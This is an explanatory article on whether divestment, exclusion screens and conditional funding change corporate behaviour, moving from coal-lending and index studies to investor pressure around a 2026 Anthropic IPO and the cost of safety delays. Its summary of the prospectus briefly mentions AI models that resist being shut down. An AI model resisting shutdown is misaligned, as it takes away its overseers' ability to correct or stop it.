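Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in real prices. Between 2002 and 2021, companies entered and left the FTSE4Good index as their ratings changed, and funds that track the index had to buy or sell their shares. Joining the index raised a company's share price by 24 basis points, which was not significantly different from zero. Dividing a price change by the share's duration, the average wait for its payouts, gives the size of the change in the yearly cost of capital. With a duration of 24 years, for instance, the cost of capital would fall by 1 basis point. The difference in average returns between clean and dirty shares was also close to zero, but its sign varied between estimates, which they attribute to imprecision. The index data fit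 their formula but are too noisy to confirm an effect as small as 0.44 basis points.

### The high returns on "sin" shares

By contrast, a 2009 study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that "sin" shares (those of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies), which many institutions refuse to hold, earned higher returns than comparable shares. If exclusion causes those higher returns, it raises the cost of capital by far more than a few basis points.

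Changing the formula's inputs cannot explain the disagreement. Suppose that sin shares make up 2% of the market, that their correlation with other shares is only 0.6, and that half of all wealth refuses to hold them. These numbers are invented and chosen to make the effect large. The formula gives 6% × 0.02 × 1 × 0.64, or less than 8 basis points. The low correlation increases the effect, but the remaining investors can easily absorb the shares of such a small industry. Either something besides exclusion explains most of the high returns, or real investors are much less willing to take over unwanted shares than the model assumes.

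Luo and Balvers (2014), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, argue that exclusion has a large effect. They treat the portfolio of shunned shares as a separate source of risk, for which investors demand a "boycott risk premium". This premium also affects companies that nobody boycotts, presumably because investors who hold many shunned shares become wary of other shares whose prices move with them. Luo and Balvers say that lawsuits, neglect by investors and the difficulty of trading the shares do not readily explain the pattern. But past returns are an uncertain guide to the cost of capital. If tobacco companies stayed profitable for longer than investors expected, their shares would have earned high returns even without a boycott.

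The dispute matters less for companies' conduct than for prices. A tobacco company can get off an exclusion list only by giving up tobacco, so even a large premium gives it little reason to improve how it runs its tobacco business.

### The boycott of South Africa

Campaigners against apartheid urged investors to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had done so, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) called the campaign the most important legislative and shareholder boycott up to that time.

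Part of their research was an event study, which compares a share's return around the date of some news with the return otherwise expected. TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008) reports that the researchers examined ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986. They found that neither political and shareholder pressure nor companies' own decisions to leave South Africa had much discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with operations there. They suggested this may be because the boycott mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries".

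They also found that the companies' involvement in South Africa was very small. A firm that earns 1% of its profit in a country loses at most about 1% of its value by leaving, and ordinary daily price movements would hide that. The result therefore doesn't show how a boycott would affect the share price of a firm whose main business was the target. It is also weak evidence about the campaign's political effect, since a boycott can embarrass a government without changing any company's share price.

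### Selling after bad news

Even if actual sales have so little effect on prices, the fear of further sales may still matter. In *Does Money Talk?*, Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022) studied what happened after companies around the world received bad publicity about their environmental or social conduct. They used news collected by RepRisk, a data provider that searches more than 80,000 sources a day. Most of the incidents were modest, such as criticism of 3M and Canon for buying from suppliers with poor environmental records. In 78% of the yearly observations, a company had no such news.

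Gantchev and colleagues then identified the investors who seemed to care about sustainability. They ranked institutions by the average sustainability rating of the companies they had held over the previous two years, rather than relying on what the institutions said about themselves, and counted the top third as conscious investors. After bad news these investors reduced their holdings more than others did, but the total amount sold was fairly small. Share prices fell further at companies with many conscious investors.

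Those companies also improved more afterwards, but only if their managers' pay depended on the share price. After an average increase in bad environmental news, companies with one standard deviation more conscious ownership cut greenhouse gas emissions per unit of revenue by 36.5% more than other companies. Their environmental and social scores rose by 7.2% more after bad news of either kind. The companies improved in the areas criticised in the news, and those that did so later won back conscious investors and gained in value. Gantchev and colleagues conclude that managers feared a larger sell-off if more bad news came.

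Sales to countries with environmentally and socially conscious populations also fell after bad news, but companies that depended on those countries did not improve their conduct. Gantchev and colleagues suggest that customers may know little about corporate policies, forget quickly or find it expensive to switch.

Gosling's criticism of another study suggests a reason for caution about this evidence. In 2021 researchers who had studied 4,500 investment funds claimed that divestment caused companies to cut their emissions faster. Gosling objected that outside pressure could have caused both the sales and the cuts. Shell and BP, for instance, faced stronger political and legal pressure than their American rivals, which might have both led investors to sell and forced the two companies to decarbonise. Companies with many conscious investors may likewise face more pressure from courts, campaigners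 and the public, or private pressure from the investors themselves. Gantchev and colleagues controlled for large conscious shareholders, and the link with managers' pay is what one would expect if the share price were the cause. But their evidence of causation is weaker than it would be if share ownership were random.

The result is easier to reconcile than it first appears with that of Heath and colleagues, who found no change in companies' conduct when ethical funds' small stakes grew. A manager who gains a few ethical shareholders has much less to worry about than one who might lose a large group of them after a scandal.

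### Firms that get dirtier when capital gets dearer

Hartzmark and Shue (2024) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that if exclusion did make capital much more expensive, polluting firms would pollute more for each dollar they earn. They reach the same conclusion in the 2026 version, where they also say that cheaper capital hardly changes how clean firms behave.

Their reasoning starts with a project that pays C next year, with payments growing at a rate g each year after that. At a cost of capital r, the project is worth C/(r − g). In another example with invented numbers, a polluter has two projects. The dirty one continues the existing business and pays $8 million a year with no growth. The clean one needs new equipment, so it pays only $4 million next year, but its payments grow by 4% a year. At a cost of capital of 8%, both are worth $100 million. If the cost of capital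 rises to 9%, the dirty project is worth $88.9 million and the clean one $80 million. The higher cost of capital lowers the clean project's value more because more of its income lies far in the future.

Something like this happened to the Danish wind-power company Ørsted, which cancelled two large wind projects off New Jersey in late 2023 and wrote down their value by $4 billion. The head of its American business blamed the higher cost of capital that came with rising interest rates.

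Hartzmark and Shue tested the idea with data from 2002 to 2020. They measured each firm's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from the electricity it bought, in tons per million dollars of revenue. They called the fifth of firms with the highest emissions "brown" and the fifth with the lowest "green". The average brown firm emitted 261 times as much as the average green firm.

To have enough data for a clear test, Hartzmark and Shue looked at many kinds of events that make money cheaper or dearer, whether or not sustainable investors had caused them. They assumed that firms would react to exclusion in a similar way. They found the following changes in brown firms:

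| What happened to the firm | Change in emissions per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|
| Its shares returned 10% in the previous year | About 8 tons lower |
| Its estimated cost of capital rose by one percentage point | About 6 tons higher |
| It fell into the worst tenth on a measure of financial distress | About 40 to 75 tons higher |

Green firms hardly reacted. Because a firm's own plans can affect its share price, Hartzmark and Shue repeated the test with the returns of other firms in the same industry, and got similar results. They also used the fact that some investors' demand for dividends is unusually high at times, which lowers the cost of capital for firms that pay large ones. In years of high demand, brown firms that paid large dividends cut their emissions by 43 tons more per million dollars of revenue than other brown firms.

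The changes are large compared with the emissions of green firms, which average 5 tons, but small compared with those of brown firms, which average about 1,300 tons (261 times as much). A one-point rise in the cost of capital therefore increases the average brown firm's emissions per dollar by only about half a percent, and its total emissions fall if the same rise shrinks the firm by more than that. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough increase in the cost of capital will reduce a polluter's total emissions by shrinking the business. Their warning applies to investors who want the product made more cleanly and would not be satisfied with less of it.

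Dividing emissions by revenue also creates a problem, because if the price of cement drops, a cement maker's emissions per dollar rise even though it makes cement exactly as before. Hartzmark and Shue found larger effects after five years than after one, so a temporary dip in sales is an unlikely explanation, but a lasting fall in prices could still account for part of the pattern. The dividend test is less open to this objection.

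A higher cost of capital could still do good if polluters knew that investors would return once they had reformed. Hartzmark and Shue found little sign of such a reward. Sustainable funds favoured firms with large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easy for a firm that emits very little. Measured per dollar of revenue, eliminating all emissions at the insurer Travelers would achieve no more than a 0.1% cut at the building-materials company Martin Marietta. The funds also held few shares in high-emitting firms, even after those firms had made substantial cuts.

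### Banks that stopped lending to coal

The clearest evidence that withholding money can change conduct comes from lending. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studies 82 banks that promised to restrict their financing of coal, in 126 policy statements issued between 2014 and 2021. These banks had previously provided 60% of the coal industry's debt financing.

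The policies varied widely. The Japanese bank MUFG ruled out new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops, but little else. Barclays also ruled out expansions of existing sites, and planned to drop any company that earned more than 50% of its revenue from coal, with the limit falling to 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030. Green and Vallee listed typical coal deals and measured the fraction that each policy would forbid, which was 0.14 for MUFG and 0.93 for Barclays.

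Banks might adopt such policies because their coal clients are already in decline and no longer want loans. To account for this, Green and Vallee calculated each coal company's exposure to the policies from the banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. A company that had raised 70% of its debt through a bank whose policy later scored 0.9, and 30% through one that scored 0.1, would have an exposure of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. With the opposite mix, its exposure would be 0.34. They then compared companies of similar size in the same country that had happened to choose different banks years earlier.

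A company with one standard deviation more exposure borrowed 20% less per year. Most of the reduction came from companies that did not borrow at all in a given year. Green and Vallee found no evidence that these companies formed new relationships with banks that still financed coal, or that they issued shares to make up the difference. Small companies and mining companies lost the most. The Australian miner Whitehaven Coal is a typical case. Its finance chief called the company's banking relationships strong in 2020, but by 2023 he said coal producers were finding it increasingly difficult to attract outside money.

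The lack of loans also affected power stations. After 2015, owners with one standard deviation more exposure to the policies were 41% more likely to close a coal plant in any given year. Before 2015, when the policies did not restrict anyone, the same measure did not predict closures. Plants that stayed open emitted less, probably because their owners ran them for fewer hours. In the working paper, Green and Vallee estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions from coal plants, without subtracting emissions from whatever replaced those plants. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction in emissions from energy production at 0.62 gigatons.

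Five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main estimate, so something unusual about their clients could distort it. Green and Vallee found that exposed companies had not been borrowing less before the policies began, which makes such a distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The closures are compatible with Hartzmark and Shue's finding that polluters become dirtier when capital costs them more. Closing a power station reduces total emissions even if the owner's remaining business emits as much per dollar as before. The banks also restricted loans for particular activities, and many would still finance a coal company's move into cleaner power. An investor who sells a polluter's shares, by contrast, makes all of its projects more expensive to finance, including the clean ones.

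### Why lenders have more power than share traders

A bank that refuses a loan withholds money from the firm itself, whereas an investor who sells existing shares only changes their owner. Replacing a bank is also harder than replacing a shareholder. Anyone can buy a listed share in seconds using public information, but a lender needs to know the borrower well. Green and Vallee point out that a firm's usual bank has information that a new one would have to collect from scratch. Many banks also lend mainly in certain regions or to certain industries, and few can finance a power station.

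The effect of a bank's refusal to lend also depends on the borrower. Coal companies need a great deal of capital, raise much of it as debt, and wait decades for their investments to pay off. A refusal does much less harm to a firm that can pay for its plans out of profits, or that many kinds of investors are eager to fund.

Even banks can fail to have an effect when too few of them take part or when they ignore their own rules. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop-removal coal mining and found no meaningful change, which Green and Vallee attribute to banks not following their own policies. Green and Vallee also cite research on Operation Choke Point, a US Department of Justice campaign that pressed banks to drop certain types of customers. The borrowers replaced all the lost credit because only a few banks were involved and other banks lent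 instead. Broad climate pledges by banks have a weaker record than specific bans on coal.

Firms can also sell the operations that banks object to. Green and Vallee cite research finding that companies under pressure sold their polluting plants, which polluted just as much under their new owners. This problem seems to have been limited in American coal power, where private, institutional and foreign owners hold only 11% of capacity.

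### Funding with conditions

Berk and van Binsbergen agree that investors have more influence when the firm receives their money directly, but they doubt that withholding it achieves much, because someone else will usually fund a profitable project. They expect an investor to achieve more by funding a worthwhile project that would otherwise lose money, since it would not happen without that investor. The coal study shows that withholding money can also work, but only where other lenders are scarce.

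An investor can also offer money on condition that the firm behaves well. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer can build a dirty factory for $100 million or a clean one for $110 million, and either would be worth $115 million once running. Ordinary investors would finance either. The owner would gain $15 million from the dirty factory and $5 million from the clean one, and so chooses the dirty one. If an ethical investor refuses to take part, the owner raises the money elsewhere and builds it anyway. But the ethical investor could offer the full $110 million for the clean factory and ask for slightly over $10 million less in return than an ordinary investor would. The owner would then gain more by building the clean one.

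The offer costs the ethical investor more than $10 million, and not every ethical investor would want to make it. One who only wants a clean portfolio can have it for free by not investing. Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp show in a theoretical paper that investors' impact depends on whether they care about the consequences, which here means caring about the dirty factory even when other people finance it.

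The investor also needs to know what the owner would have done without the offer. Daniel Green and Benjamin Roth point out that ethical money has little effect if it only replaces other money. If the owner was going to build the clean factory anyway, perhaps because a customer had insisted on it, the ethical investor gives up more than $10 million without changing what gets built.

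## Withholding capital from AI developers

The banks that stopped lending to coal companies had power over them because the companies needed loans and few other lenders would replace those banks. AI developers also need enormous amounts of money, but in 2026 investors were competing to provide it.

### Where developers get their money

Google and Meta pay for most of their AI work with profits from their other businesses, so screening new investments puts little pressure on them. But even Google sought outside money in 2026, when it announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June.

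OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no rich parent company, have sold new shares to selected investors in private rounds. Much of the money has come from the cloud and chip companies that supply them, and state investment funds have also taken part. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led the $30 billion round that Anthropic raised in February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Choo Yong Cheen, who heads GIC's private equity investments, praised Anthropic for "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale", but general praise for a developer's safety record doesn't hold it to any particular promise.

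| Source of money | Example | Where a safety screen could have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company's profits | Google, Meta | Almost nowhere, since the developer asks no outsider for the money |
| Private rounds | Anthropic's $30 billion round | Before investors pay, if enough of them agree on a condition |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | $26 billion of Anthropic shares in November 2026 | Unlikely, because suppliers earn more when the developer grows |
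| Shares sold to the public | SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026 | At the sale itself, and afterwards only through the share price |
| Loans, bonds and leases | A reported $36 billion chip lease for Anthropic | Whenever the developer borrows or renews a loan |

Debt is the source of capital most like the coal case. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, which serves private-market investors, mentions the chip lease, which was being divided among several lenders. The newsletter thezvi puts Anthropic's credit rating at BB+, one notch below investment grade, which cautious lenders prefer. A few large banks that attached safety conditions to such deals might have more influence than thousands of shareholders, but only if Anthropic could not easily replace the banks.

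### Two letters and a record share sale

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The company receives most of the money, so investors who refuse to take part withhold capital from it. Anthropic began the process on 1 June 2026 by sending regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. Anthropic (2026) said this gave it "the option to go public".

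On 15 October Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He urged the company to delay its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down a month earlier. Levine said the same prudence should apply to the timing of an IPO, Daily Sabah reported.

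Levine oversees pension funds with about $330 billion in assets, but they had only about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, through private equity funds. Neither report mentions a threat to stay out of the offering. The letter was closer to engagement than to a screen because Anthropic faced no definite loss if it ignored it.

Six state financial officers sent their own letter in November, asking, among other things, for estimates of what delays of 6, 12 and 24 months would cost. This was more useful than just asking for a pause, because an investor who knows the cost of a delay can judge whether a developer's promise to wait is believable.

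Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about Levine's letter. It also declined to discuss its prospectus for the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), citing the "quiet period" rules that restrict what companies may say during an IPO. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about what the letters achieved inside the company. The timetable is better evidence. Anthropic published its prospectus eleven days after Levine wrote and was selling shares within five weeks of his request.

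In one more protest on 18 November, the day before trading began, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark among them. That evening Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had announced, and increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

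Buyers paid $81.3 billion for shares in Anthropic's IPO. About $79.4 billion of this went to the company and the rest to its founders, who sold some of their own shares. Suppliers including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares privately, which took the total to $107 billion. No company had ever raised so much in an IPO. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

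### What the prospectus told investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that resist being shut down, and of progress too fast for its safeguards. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School, who said the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

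A risk section warns investors and protects the company from later claims that it hid something, but it doesn't commit the company to better conduct. In the prospectus, Anthropic also states that it cannot assure investors it will achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Investors who screened for frank disclosure would rate the prospectus highly without learning how Anthropic would behave if safety became expensive.

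*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft of the filing in which Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Anthropic did not say how much it spends on safety research, although it had said elsewhere that this work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. It told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier partly depends on releasing them steadily. It also wrote that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI.

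Slower growth would be dangerous for Anthropic because its customers pay by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that disappointing growth could leave the company short of cash and increase the risk of default. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

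On the day of the listing, Amodei made a firmer promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. But thezvi interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that everything beyond letting in outside evaluators depends on the rest of the industry. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic expects always to be confident enough to continue. An investor who wants to hold the company to the promise would need to know what evidence would make it stop, and for how long.

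### What a delay might cost

The six officers asked about delays. Judging roughly from published figures, a short delay would not have bankrupted Anthropic. On 30 September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due within a year. With no revenue, it could have met those commitments from savings, but not its salaries and other costs as well. The share sale then added about $105 billion.

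The larger cost is lost growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed* reports that Anthropic's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. If the run rate would otherwise keep rising by $10 billion a month, and a delay to the next model freezes it, the company loses 10/12 × T²/2 billion dollars of revenue over T months.

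| Length of delay | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| 6 months | $15 billion |
| 12 months | $60 billion |
| 24 months | $240 billion |

Doubling the delay quadruples the loss, because the gap between actual and expected sales widens every month. These figures are only an illustration. The loss could be smaller, since analysts expect slower growth than this and existing models might keep attracting customers during a delay. It could also be larger if customers left for a rival. Either way, a promise to hold a model back for a few months is much easier to believe than one to hold it back for two years.

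### How many buyers would have had to refuse

Before an IPO, banks collect orders for shares from investors. Orders for Anthropic's shares were about twice the number on offer after one day and six times after three, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s $64bn IPO six times oversubscribed*, citing Reuters. Gulf News' *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer* gives Bloomberg's later figure of close to seven times. Reuters and Bloomberg both got their figures from unnamed people with knowledge of the sale.

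Investors ordered seven times as many shares as were on offer, so the offering would have fallen short only if they had withdrawn more than six-sevenths of their orders. At the top of the announced price range, that is about $386 billion of orders, more than all the assets of New York City's pension funds.

The order book probably overstated demand. Bankers had warned that existing backers would come first and that some buyers would get fewer shares than they expected. An investor who wants 100 shares and expects to receive half of any order has a reason to order 200. If every order was twice as large as the buyer wanted, true demand was 3.5 times the offering, and 71% of it would have had to disappear for the offering to fall short. The later increase to 980 million shares lowers that percentage further, because seven times the original number of shares is only 5.9 times the new one.

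| Real demand as a share of orders | Withdrawals needed, 825 million shares | Withdrawals needed, 980 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 86% | 83% |
| Half | 71% | 66% |
| One-third | 57% | 49% |

Even in the last case, about half of the real buyers would have had to refuse on safety grounds. The table also leaves out anyone who would replace the buyers who withdraw, but buyers who had expected a small allocation would probably have accepted a larger one. The investor doubts that Reuters reported were about forecasts and how few questions the company would answer. At one group presentation, institutional investors had no call on which they could ask questions.

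Withdrawals by investors can lower the price of a share offering well before there are enough of them to make it fail. Suppose the banks want orders for four times the shares on offer, so that the price holds up once trading starts. Investors would order five times the shares at $80 and four times at $83, so the banks choose $83. If a fifth of the investors then refuse to buy because the developer broke a safety promise, orders fall to 3.2 times the offering at $83 and four times at $80, and the banks lower the price to $80.

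If each of the 956 million new shares sells for $3 less, Anthropic raises about $2.9 billion less, even if no investor expects the sale to fail. This penalty is less than a fifth of the revenue that a six-month delay might cost on the assumptions above. If such a delay were the only way to win those investors back, Anthropic would do better to accept the lower price. But $2.9 billion could easily pay for independent testing or better security.

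In the real offering, many buyers wanted more shares than they could get, even at $83. At the first day's closing price, the new shares were worth about $13.5 billion more than Anthropic had received for them. Companies often set IPO prices low on purpose, so this was not necessarily a mistake. But the unmet demand suggests that a modest number of refusals to buy would not have changed the price.

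The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees, which was less than the $2 trillion some had expected in early October. Levine wrote his letter between early October and the offering, but it is a poor explanation for the fall. Technology shares had dropped sharply, reportedly because of higher interest rates, worries about the amount of AI debt, and the prospect of tighter rules for data centres. As the last of these suggests, regulation can affect a developer's valuation even when no investor applies a screen.

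Anthropic also didn't urgently need the money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* quotes a managing partner at Peter Thiel's family office who asked why a company with such reserves was listing. If a boycott had succeeded, Anthropic could have kept training models and listed later. A boycott would be a more serious threat in a few years if Anthropic's huge computing bills came due and its revenue was lower than expected.

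### Funds that buy automatically

Levine's pension funds were likely to become larger shareholders in Anthropic whatever he thought of its safety, because for their own investments they follow the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. A spokesperson for his office told AFP that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once the index included Anthropic.

An index fund tries to match the return of its index, so it holds each company in proportion to its weight in the index. Most large indexes base that weight on the value of the shares that outsiders can trade. If a pension fund has $100 billion tracking an index, and a newly listed company makes up 0.1% of that index, the fund has to buy $100 million of the company's shares, roughly fourteen times New York's $7 million exposure. It buys them at the market price, and no analyst reads the company's safety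 framework first. When early investors and employees become free to sell their shares, the company's weight rises and the fund has to buy more.

Index funds usually buy shares from other investors, so the developer receives nothing directly. But IPO buyers know that the funds will buy later, which makes them more willing to pay a high price and so weakens a boycott of the IPO. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could enter the Nasdaq-100, a widely followed index, after fifteen trading days.

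A pension fund can avoid holding the company by ordering a custom version of the index that excludes it, but the fund's returns will then differ from the market's, and the difference grows with the size of the company. All six of the officers who wrote in November had signed a 2025 letter about this problem. In *State Officials' Letter to Asset Managers*, Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the 100 largest companies make up more than 70% of the value of the American stock market, and called such holdings "structurally inescapable" for many institutions. They used this to argue for the right to press companies for change, since an investor who cannot sell needs another way to influence a company.

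Norway's oil fund faced the same cost when its ethics rules could have forced it to sell large technology holdings, and parliament suspended the rules. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares. If they earned 10 percentage points more than the rest of the portfolio in a year, selling them all would have cost the fund about 1.5 points of return. The US government had also complained about an earlier sale, so the size of these holdings may not have been the only reason for the suspension.

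Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, so an ethics rule that applied to it would meet the same difficulty. A large fund can adopt an AI safety screen most easily before a developer enters the index.

### A share price that can push either way

Listing has also tied a great deal of personal wealth to Anthropic's share price. Each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A 1% fall in the share price would reduce each founder's wealth by at least $200 million on paper.

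In the study of bad publicity by Gantchev and colleagues, companies improved their conduct after a scandal only if their managers' pay depended on the share price and many of their investors cared about conduct. Anthropic now clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on who holds the shares, and investors who paid $83 for fast growth may punish a delay more than a safety lapse. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company made safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to press it. The founders control a majority of the ordinary votes, which protects them from being outvoted, but they could still lose money.

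Critics say that money was already shaping Anthropic's promises before the listing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it weakened its pause pledge. This is accurate but proves little, since the valuation was rising so steadily that almost anything the company did would have coincided with an increase. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. The prospectus gives that claim some support by tying revenue closely to new releases, but it doesn't identify a particular safety decision that investors changed.

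### Terms that funders have set

Funders have attached firm conditions to their money, but the best-known ones concerned profit. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, which was then controlled by a non-profit and capped the returns investors could earn. They could ask for their money back if the company had not changed this structure within two years. In April 2025 SoftBank announced it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total would fall to as little as $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year.

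OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. It turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a social mission alongside profit, and removed the cap on returns. Unlike most safety screens, SoftBank's condition had a single clear requirement, a deadline, and a penalty of up to $20 billion in investment that OpenAI would not receive if it failed. But OpenAI's management also wanted the change, so the condition probably made it faster and more certain without being its only cause.

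The condition made OpenAI reorganise on a timetable and pushed it towards giving investors more of the profits. Investors left it to public officials to ask for safeguards. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have blocked the restructuring, obtained commitments that the non-profit would keep control and that a safety committee could halt the release of a model.

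In November 2023, about 35 venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI organised by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. They agreed to make reasonable efforts to encourage the companies they fund to assess risks, test their products and be open about how those products work. They also agreed to consult the commitments when deciding on new investments. The commitments don't set a minimum standard that a company must meet to receive funding, so they fall short of a screen.

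One later investment suggests that the pledge demanded little. In June 2024, General Catalyst, whose chief executive had helped found Responsible Innovation Labs, led a €600 million round for the French developer Mistral. Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit a month earlier to publish a frontier safety framework, but two years later it had not. General Catalyst could have insisted on publication before Mistral received the money. Its pledge did not specifically require a published framework, though, and it may have pressed for better practices in private.

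## Setting a standard that firms can pass

A screen with no minimum standard gives firms nothing to aim for. The same is true of a ban on a whole industry, as Gosling pointed out for oil companies. Investors can instead stay in the industry but hold only the firms that meet an achievable standard.

*Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares the two policies in a theoretical model of an investor who cares about returns and about the harm that firms do. If she excludes a polluting firm, it has less capital and does less harm, but its manager has no reason to clean up. If she invests on condition that the firm reforms, the manager has a reason, but the investor's money also helps the firm grow. If, for example, the reform cut a cement maker's harm per ton by 10% and the extra capital let it make 15% more cement, total harm would rise by 3.5% (0.9 × 1.15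 = 1.035).

The investor in the model also struggles to make her offer believable because she cannot commit to future trades. Suppose a firm pays for a reform in spring and she decides in autumn whether to buy its shares. If she dislikes pollution strongly enough, she will exclude even the reformed firm because it still pollutes. The manager foresees this and doesn't reform. If she hardly cares, she will buy the shares either way and so has no influence. Only investors with an intermediate level of concern get any reform. A published rule that somebody else applies would remove much of this difficulty, since the investor could not easily change her mind after the firm had paid.

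The reform must also be visible to the market. In an earlier version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues showed that if only the investor knows that a firm has reformed, she can't hold its shares, because everyone else will accuse her of backing a polluter. But more disclosure can also weaken the incentive to reform for a manager who cares about the share price, because the price then reflects the cost of the reform more fully.

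### Which firms respond to a pass mark

The incentive depends on how far a firm is from the line. Suppose that passing a screen is worth $10 million a year to any firm, the pass mark is 60 out of 100, and each extra point costs $500,000 a year. (The numbers are invented.)

| Firm's score | Yearly cost of reaching 60 | Yearly gain from passing, after that cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20 million | −$10 million | Stay at 20 |
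| 45 | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | Rise to 60 |
| 58 | $1 million | $9 million | Rise to 60 |
| 75 | None | Already passes | Stay, or save $7.5 million by slipping to 60 |

The firm at 58 has the strongest reason to improve. Firms below 40 are too far from the pass mark to try for it, so the firm at 20 behaves exactly as it would under a blanket ban. Raising the pass mark to 80 would lead the firm at 75 to improve by five points, but the firms at 45 and 58 would give up, because reaching 80 would cost them $17.5 million and $11 million respectively.

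The lower mark produces 17 points of improvement if the best firm stays where it is, but only two if that firm drops to the mark. An investor can reduce this problem by using several grades or by announcing that the mark will rise.

Companies that exceed a standard do seem to slip back toward it. In the early 1990s KLD, one of the first agencies to rate companies' social conduct, began to label large American companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. Its founders hoped the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies labelled generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average above 2% of profits to about 1.5%, and that companies below the threshold did not respond.

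Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers didn't want the label because shareholders at the time might think a generous company was wasting their money. They found that financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise well-rated firms, though slowly. If so, the companies were trying to lose an unwelcome label, rather than saving money once they had passed. Under either explanation, a pass mark improves firms' behaviour only if they value passing.

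### Companies threatened with removal from an index

The stock index FTSE4Good, which Berk and van Binsbergen used to separate clean firms from dirty ones, provides the best test of a reachable standard. In 2002 its operator, FTSE, tightened the environmental criteria for membership. Mackenzie, Rees and Rodionova (2011), in *Change for Good*, followed 1,046 large companies worldwide that did not meet the new criteria. FTSE gave the 388 that were already in the index until 2005 to comply or lose their place, and contacted them repeatedly to explain what it wanted. FTSE did not contact the other 658, which were outside the index.

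By 2005, 49% of the threatened members met the new criteria, compared with 23% of the outsiders. If the members had complied at the outsiders' rate, about 100 fewer companies would have passed.

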